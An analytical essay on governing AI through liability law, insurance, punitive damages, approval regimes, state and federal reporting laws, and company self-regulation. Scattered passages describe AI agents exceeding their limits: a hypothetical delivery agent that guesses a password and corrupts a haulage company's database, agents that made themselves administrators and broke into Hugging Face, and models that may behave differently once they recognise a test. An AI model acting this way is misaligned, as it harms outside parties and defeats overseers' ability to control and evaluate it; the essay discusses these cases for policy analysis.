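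It is less certain that concern leads to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, March 2026) argued that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. AI was nevertheless a major issue in the congressional elections that November. Talk of unstoppable AI didn't prevent this, but concern might have grown faster without such talk.

Fatalism among legislators could still matter. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes Senator Blumenthal as saying of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and concludes that belief in inevitability led him to dismiss laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. That conclusion goes too far, since in 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to obtain licences. He seems to have thought a pause unrealistic but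 regulation worthwhile, which is a more natural combination than Kendall-Taylor's argument suggests.

Nobody has shown that calling AI unstoppable reduces support for regulation. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same warning about AI and varying only the last sentence. Some people would read that nobody can stop AI, others would read that governments can, and the rest would read neither. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative survey to test how words and pictures affect opinion on funding and banning AI. A new study could also ask about specific laws and then invite people to write to their representative, because people who have given up hope might still say in a survey that they support more regulation.

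## Holding companies liable for harm

A government can make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent that harm, without telling them what to build. Lawyers call this liability, and most of the rules are much older than AI.

### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it took less care than it reasonably should have, and that this caused their loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs B, when B is less than the loss L that the precaution would prevent multiplied by the probability P of that loss:

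$$B < P \times L$$

Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company therefore isn't liable for every accident involving its product. A kitchen knife, for example, isn't defective just because it can cut someone. American courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which claimants usually try to show by describing a safer design that the company could have used at a reasonable cost.

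In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their complaint alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

A company is liable for failure to warn if it didn't adequately tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about, and a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found this allegation sufficient for her claim to proceed. Under Florida law, however, claimants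 can't win a failure-to-warn claim if they didn't read the warnings the company provided.

### An agent that breaks into a haulage company

Suppose a wholesaler buys an AI agent to chase late deliveries. The agent's maker has instructed it never to enter a computer system without permission. When the agent can't find out where a lorry is, it guesses the password to the haulage company's booking system and corrupts the database while searching it, costing the haulage company $200,000.

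In a negligence case, the instruction would help the maker only if relying on it was reasonable. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has an accident like this each year, so the expected harm is $200 per customer. Software that blocks any login the customer hasn't approved would have cost the maker $50 per customer and prevented nine out of ten such accidents. Since it would have prevented $180 of expected harm per customer, leaving it out was careless by Hand's formula. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing this. The wholesaler may be negligent too, if it gave the agent unnecessary access.

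Under strict liability, it doesn't matter much that the haulage company never bought the agent. Florida, for instance, lets foreseeable bystanders sue, according to the Garcia ruling. Businesses presumably don't expect a delivery assistant to guess passwords, and the software that blocks logins is an obvious safer design. The fault is probably in the design because every copy of the agent has the same weights. The haulage company might also argue that the agent had a manufacturing defect, but that would mean it differed from its maker's design, like a car with a cracked brake disc. A warning to the wholesaler that agents sometimes ignore instructions would do little for the maker's defence, because the haulage company never saw it.

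A bigger obstacle is that American courts often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites De Leon v. DraftKings, in which a federal court dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law required a physical injury. The haulage company would have to persuade a court that corrupted data is damaged property, or find another legal basis for its claim.

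### What American courts have decided

The Garcia ruling of May 2025 is the best-known decision on whether a chatbot is a product. Character Technologies had asked the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also held that the company owed a duty of care because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. The judge said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.

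According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. The *Garcia* ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts don't have to follow. The free-speech group FIRE objects that the judge gave the First Amendment only a cursory analysis (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early victories like this might give claimants "false hope" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). Both criticisms apply more strongly to claims about what a chatbot wrote than to the haulage company's claim, since guessing a password isn't much like expressing an idea.

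OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. It argued this in October against three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, adding that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). OpenAI is using the same defence in California, where it faces 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. There it calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product (Infobae (2026), in *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*). The claimants say OpenAI should have alerted the police after its safety system flagged the attacker's account. OpenAI says it doesn't have a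 psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether to move the case to Canada.

Other rulings in 2026 were procedural. In San Francisco, a state court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Many claimants allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" that aims to please users and so reinforces their delusions or suicidal thoughts, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) sets out how to manage the suits together and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In April, a federal judge let the family of a man who killed his mother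 and himself continue a suit against OpenAI even though the mother's estate was suing in a state court. The ruling was about whether the two cases overlapped too much, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

In a similar case about social media, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge drew the same line between design and content as the judge in Garcia, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under consumer protection law, as Texas has done, claiming that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT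 safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

### The AI LEAD Act, and whether new laws are needed

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A developer would be liable if it designed a system without reasonable care, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty or sold a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous (PolicyRisk, *AI LEAD Act*). Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue under federal law within four years, even over harm that occurred before the act passed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions whether allowing suits over earlier harm would be fair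 to the companies (*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*).

PolicyRisk's record shows that the bill hadn't got beyond its introduction by the end of August 2026. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. Not every liability bill favours claimants. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish information about how the tools work.

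Opponents think the AI LEAD Act would hold back American AI and the wider economy (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Huang thinks Congress should wait until existing law has a clear gap.

OpenAI's lawyers argue that ChatGPT isn't a product, which is a good reply to Huang. If they are right, strict product liability doesn't apply to the most widely used AI system in the world, leaving a sizeable gap. Several judges have let claims against AI companies past the first stage, as Khan notes, so people can sue under existing law. But that law isn't yet clear enough for a company or a victim to predict who will win, so companies have less reason to take any particular precaution.

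### The European Union's directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product whether people install it or use it online, so OpenAI's distinction between products and services wouldn't help it much in the EU. The directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). Older products stay under rules from 1985 unless a company substantially modifies them, for instance through an update.

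Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A warning can't make up for an otherwise defective design. A company that can still update its software is also generally liable for defects that arise after release.

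The directive addresses several problems that worry American claimants. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

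The haulage company would nevertheless get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally. A pensioner could claim if the agent had wiped her home computer, but only for material loss, so she would get nothing for files she could restore from a free backup. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim either, and OpenAI could also argue that it never placed its research model on the European market. Businesses have to rely on national law, such as negligence. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

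Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This could matter a great deal for AI, since developers can't list everything a model will do. The directive lets member states remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

### How expected damages change a company's choices

Companies can calculate their likely damages before anything goes wrong. Suppose the maker of the delivery agent has 100,000 customers. Without the login software, it can expect 100 accidents a year, costing $20 million in all. The software would cost $5 million and prevent $18 million of the harm. The company would install it if it had to pay for all the harm, but would have little financial reason to if it paid for none.

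If only one victim in five won compensation, the software would save the company $3.6 million in damages but cost $5 million, so the company would leave it out. The rules of evidence and procedure therefore matter even to people who never go to court.

Once the software is in place, the company has probably taken reasonable care, so under negligence it would pay nothing for the remaining $2 million of harm. Under strict liability, it may have to pay for that harm, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to stop selling the agent if the harm costs more than the agent is worth.

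Supporters think liability suits a technology that changes quickly. Legislators don't have to know which safeguards will work on next year's models, because the choice is left to the developers, who know the models best. The standard of reasonable care also rises as better safeguards appear, without a new statute. Durbin said that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Sam Altman of OpenAI has advocated light regulation, arguing that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times. Liability is compatible with much of that, since companies don't need permission to release a model, but they have to pay for the harm it causes.

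Liability rules adapt faster than courts decide cases. Garcia sued in October 2024, and the case ended without a judgment on the merits. Companies can respond to the threat of damages long before a verdict, but they have to guess how large the threat is until courts have decided some cases.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. If a harm of size H happens with probability p and the company's assets are worth A, then even in a perfect court system its expected payment is

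$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. (US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so this is equivalent to about 770,000 deaths.) The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If it could remove the risk by spending $3 billion on safety, society would gain $7 billion overall. But the company would lose $2 billion, so liability alone wouldn't persuade it to spend the money.

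Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worse with smaller developers. A start-up worth $1 billion, with the same model and the same risk, would expect to pay only $1 million. A large company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The EU directive forbids countries to cap a company's liability, but bankruptcy still limits what the company can pay. Member states may set up funds for victims who can't get compensation from anyone else, but a fund makes developers more careful only if they pay into it in proportion to the risks they create.

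### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against harm before they release a model. Insurers would then have a reason to check developers' safeguards and charge more for dangerous systems. This works best when the developer couldn't pay for the harm but an insurer could. Suppose a developer worth $100 million sells agents with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The developer can lose at most $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million, although the expected harm is $50 million. A compulsory policy for the full $5 billion would cost at least $50 million unless the developer reduced the risk.

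A company couldn't buy enough insurance to cover the $10 trillion disaster. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024. If our trillion-dollar company also bought $500 billion of cover, its expected cost would rise from $1 billion to about $1.5 billion, still well short of $10 billion. Moody's observes in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that insurers are used to technologies that spread slowly while people learn how safe they are, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI. Moody's adds that the insurance industry would not survive the *AI 2027* scenario, in which humanity dies out.

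Each American nuclear plant site has to carry $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all the reactor owners contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. The pool gives owners a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, which would be useful among AI developers too. But the law caps the industry's liability at about $16 billion, so if the damage were greater, victims would have to depend on Congress for the rest.

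Insurers also need data to set a price. They can estimate a driver's risk from data on millions of other drivers, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. An insurer that charges too little may even make a company less careful, because the company has handed over the risk without paying its full price.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If a company causes an accident it can pay for, but the accident could easily have been a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases. He also favours strict liability and compulsory insurance for dangerous AI.

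In the example, the company's expected payment is $9 billion too low. Suppose the flaw that might cause the disaster has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. If the company knew it would have to pay $90 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, its expected payment would rise by $9 billion. The company could afford the $90 billion, so the threat would be credible. It would then have good reason to spend the $3 billion on safety.

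Weil's logic is sound, but a court would need to know the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If the probability was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $9 billion, not $90 billion. Experts disagree about such risks by much more than a factor of ten. The larger award would also be 1,800 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the damage would be constitutional, but in 1993 it had upheld an award 526 times the damage, partly because the potential harm was much greater. Congress might help by authorising such awards, although the courts would still review them.

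The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening and becoming known. The incidents of 2026 seem to qualify, since the damage was modest and more capable agents might do far worse. But a company that faced a $90 billion bill for a near miss would have a strong incentive to hide it. Weil's remedy would therefore work better if companies also had to report incidents and faced serious penalties for concealing them.

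### Proving who caused the harm

Proving causation may be easier when an agent damages a computer than when a person acts after talking to a chatbot. The haulage company might have a log of every command, while the claimants in the Tumbler Ridge litigation have to connect ChatGPT with a human attacker's decision. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That doesn't settle the matter, because the claimants complain that OpenAI failed to act on earlier conversations about gun violence. OpenAI has also asked the court to keep the full account history secret, arguing that disclosure could harm the police investigation.

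Even with good logs, a victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. A smaller organisation might never have found out whose they were. Disclosure rules like the EU's help only once the claimant has identified a defendant, so requiring developers to make their agents traceable would benefit victims.

### Weights that anyone can download

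The EU directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for any defects in it, but the people who wrote it, such as hobbyists and university researchers, aren't. Courts will have to decide how far the exemption protects a large company that publishes model weights for free to attract customers to its other services, and whether a model counts as open source when its developer keeps the training data secret.

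Someone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer under the directive. If a criminal strips out the safeguards and uses the model himself, victims can sue him, but they would have to find him and he may have no money, so they would probably prefer to sue the original developer. The developer could argue that the defect arose after release, a defence that is largely unavailable to a company that still controls its software. The victims could answer that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

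If courts accept the developer's argument, companies could reduce their liability by giving up control of their models. That would be perverse, since a company that keeps the weights private can at least correct a fault. Judges or legislators could avoid this by assessing the developer's decision to publish the weights, based on the misuse it could foresee at the time.

### Harm that no court can compensate

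Compensation requires someone to receive it and a working court to order it. If an AI system killed everyone, its maker would pay nothing, so the expected payment for that risk is zero, even less than the $1 billion in the example. Directors still have a reason to avoid such a disaster, because they would die too, but that won't restrain those who think the risk is negligible. Punitive damages for smaller accidents could help, but only if one happened before the disaster.

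A court can sometimes act before harm occurs by ordering a company to stop doing something dangerous. California has asked a judge to order changes to the way OpenAI tests its models, but the state could point to dozens of past incidents. Someone suing to prevent a new kind of disaster would have to persuade a judge with no past incidents to cite, and the company would probably hold most of the relevant evidence.

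## Approval, audits and self-regulation

Anyone who asks a court to prevent a new kind of disaster has to show that the danger is real. An approval rule instead requires the company to convince a regulator that its product is safe before selling it. Around June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for binding AI rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, with agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model, according to the Los Angeles Times. The former UNESCO official Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, also compares high-risk AI with medicines and bridges. Of Amodei's three examples, drugs and aircraft need approval before they are sold, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government mostly intervenes afterwards.

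### How a drug or an aircraft gets approved

In the United States, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start human trials 30 days later unless the agency objects. Early trials test the drug on a few dozen people to find a safe dose. Later trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients. The company then submits its data, its manufacturing methods and a proposed label. The FDA's doctors and statisticians analyse the data themselves, and its inspectors may visit the factory.

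The FDA approves a drug for particular uses at particular doses, and can require further studies as a condition of approval. Afterwards the company has 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and the agency can withdraw its approval. This process can still miss serious risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. About 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when Merck, its maker, took it off the market after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

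An aircraft manufacturer begins by agreeing with the FAA which safety rules apply to its design. The FAA can add special conditions for features the rules don't cover. The manufacturer then has to use calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets every rule. In one test, engineers load the wings to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. The FAA certifies the design, the factory and each finished aircraft, and any major change also needs its approval. If a dangerous fault appears later, the agency can order repairs or ground the fleet.

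### Where the comparison with a frontier model fails

| Step | Drug or aircraft | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trials for a named use, or tests against agreed rules | Test results, but no agreed list of uses or rules |
| Who judges it | Agency staff who can repeat the analysis | Few officials have the skills or the computing power |
| Conditions | Approved uses, doses or flight limits | Limits on access and tools, though customers find new uses |
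| Monitoring | Reports of side effects and faults | Logs for a model the company hosts; nothing for downloaded copies |
| Recall | Withdrawal or grounding | Easy for a hosted model, impossible for published weights |

A regulator can weigh a drug's benefits against its harms because it knows what the drug is for. Doctors accept hair loss from a cancer treatment but not from a cold remedy. A frontier model has no fixed use, and the same model may write a birthday poem and rewrite a power station's software. Regulators could approve models for particular jobs, such as diagnosis, but this would not address actions for which no company would seek approval, such as breaking into Hugging Face.

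A model's risks also depend on its tools. Regulators could follow aviation law by approving the model together with its tools and requiring new approval for a major change. That would work for the tools a developer supplies, but it would be much harder for tools that customers add, because businesses connect agents to new software all the time, whereas airlines rarely fit new engines.

The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before sale would have missed it. Drug regulation starts earlier than that. A company needs the FDA's consent before it gives a new compound to its first volunteer, because that is when the compound can first hurt someone. For an AI model, the equivalent moment might be when a developer first lets it act on a network with its safeguards switched off.

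The hardest difference to overcome is in what the tests prove. Suppose a side effect has a probability p of occurring in each patient. The chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the FDA can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 future patients will have it. This works because the future patients resemble the ones in the trial. An AI model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reveal the difference.

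Aviation regulators face a similar problem. They want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly three billion hours to check. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of the parts, and design the aircraft so that no single failure can bring it down. They can't do this for a neural network, which has no comparable list of parts. They could come closer with the sandbox, permissions and circuit breakers around the network, so an aviation-style regulator might do best to certify those.

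### Reporting, audit and permission

A reporting rule requires a developer to give information to the authorities or the public. An audit rule requires the developer to allow outside checks, and a permission rule requires it to wait for official approval. Drug and aircraft laws use all three, while the laws on frontier AI rely mostly on reporting.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
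|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
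| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, but 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Much the same | As in New York, plus an annual outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | In force | Developers that volunteer | Let the government examine a model early | None |

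None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A company that notifies the European Commission of a new model can release it without waiting for a reply, although the Commission can later restrict the model or order it off the market. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a company that promises little can easily pass.

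The state fines are tiny relative to the leading companies' revenue. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the largest Illinois fine for a repeated violation equals about 48 minutes of its revenue. The European maximum for Anthropic would be roughly $1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and people who are harmed can't sue under it.

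The closest thing the United States has to an approval process for AI models is the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period in which the government can examine a model before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence. Yet the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic that month, so a developer that refuses the voluntary review can't be sure the government will leave it alone.

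### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the day of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers, which had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, would need a safety framework, an annual audit and a place on a federal register. They couldn't legally develop or run a frontier model without registering, but the registration form covers names, addresses and owners, and officials couldn't refuse an application on safety grounds.

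The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a government licence. Unlike the auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weak because a company could meet it without taking worthwhile precautions. In the earlier example, a company could spend $3 billion to remove a 0.1% chance of its model causing $10 trillion of harm. Judge Hand's formula would require that precaution because it costs less than the $10 billion of expected harm. Under the bill, if the model's expected benefits were $50 billion, they would already outweigh that harm, so the precaution would be optional unless the regulations required more.

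According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The FDA, by contrast, can withhold approval until a company has made its case.

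*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, observes that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. For example, the bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident without defining the term. OpenAI's security team discovered on 4 July that agents had made themselves administrators, so a report would arguably have been due by 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who read the report could have asked questions, but to suspend the tests, the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to show in advance.

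The coverage has another gap. The new federal official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

Other bills address some of the same issues. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress and wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't endorsed her changes by the start of December.

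### What companies promise on their own

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to safeguards once a model has those abilities. California's law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they can still change them if they give their reasons.

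Anthropic has dropped one of its own safety commitments. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In the game between two racers, this reasoning is sound for a player who expects the other to race. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety when they face competition, so the commitment no longer applies when outsiders most need it. Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining, which shows that it can still hold back, though nobody else could have made it do so.

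In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the agents' messages in May, long before METR and Redwood's researchers arrived. Their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded", which seems fair, given the limits on what Apollo Research is allowed to study.

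The White House accord followed at the end of September. Executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, the Los Angeles Times reports. It calls on companies to adopt internal controls that prevent their products from hacking outside systems, assign an internal team to check that products work as intended, hire external auditors, and have an independent committee of the board oversee AI development. It gives the government no role in enforcement. The critic Gary Marcus summarised the signatories' position as "We agree not to be regulated", adding that they refuse to give the public a voice and ask to be trusted.

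The companies have some good reasons for wanting to regulate themselves. They understand their models better than officials do, and can change a procedure in a week. But rivals who agree to delay their products may break competition law. According to Khan, Amodei has therefore proposed an antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. The exemption would solve the legal problem, but companies that are allowed to agree on delays might also agree on other things. A binding government rule could impose the same delay without a private agreement.

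Khan's main objection is based on Meta's history. Meta began setting up its own oversight around 2018, apparently to prevent regulation, and jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children. This is good evidence that a company may hide bad news from the public while advertising its own oversight. It doesn't show that every internal control is a sham. The accord's auditors could be useful if a law gave them access and protected them from dismissal.

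Governments aren't always stricter than companies. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Ramos sees this as a sign that public institutions have failed, because they left a private company to defend basic limits. The episode also means that an AI regulator would need some independence from the parts of government that buy the industry's products.

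### How companies influence the rules

The desire for profit gives companies a reason both to avoid fines and to keep them small. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result, because a few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses only a little.

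AI companies have spent heavily on politics. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its federal disclosures. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, though it also lobbies on many other issues. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation, and one of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

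Spending doesn't prove influence, but the history of particular rules offers some evidence. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, and the governor negotiated both down by 90%. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. A draft of Trump's executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Each change has other possible explanations, such as wanting to match California's law or fear of falling behind. Together they suggest that companies often succeed in weakening a rule's details.

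The industry doesn't always get its way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry then failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut. In Utah, a letter from the White House helped kill a bill on frontier models by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, but he later defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress. Regulatory capture is easiest when few people are paying attention, and many people were paying attention to AI regulation in 2026.

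The current fight is over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association says conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. He gives the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they would need to do it. That conflict is real, but it is a poor argument for preempting frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois have copied each other so closely that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

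The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that state laws slow adoption.

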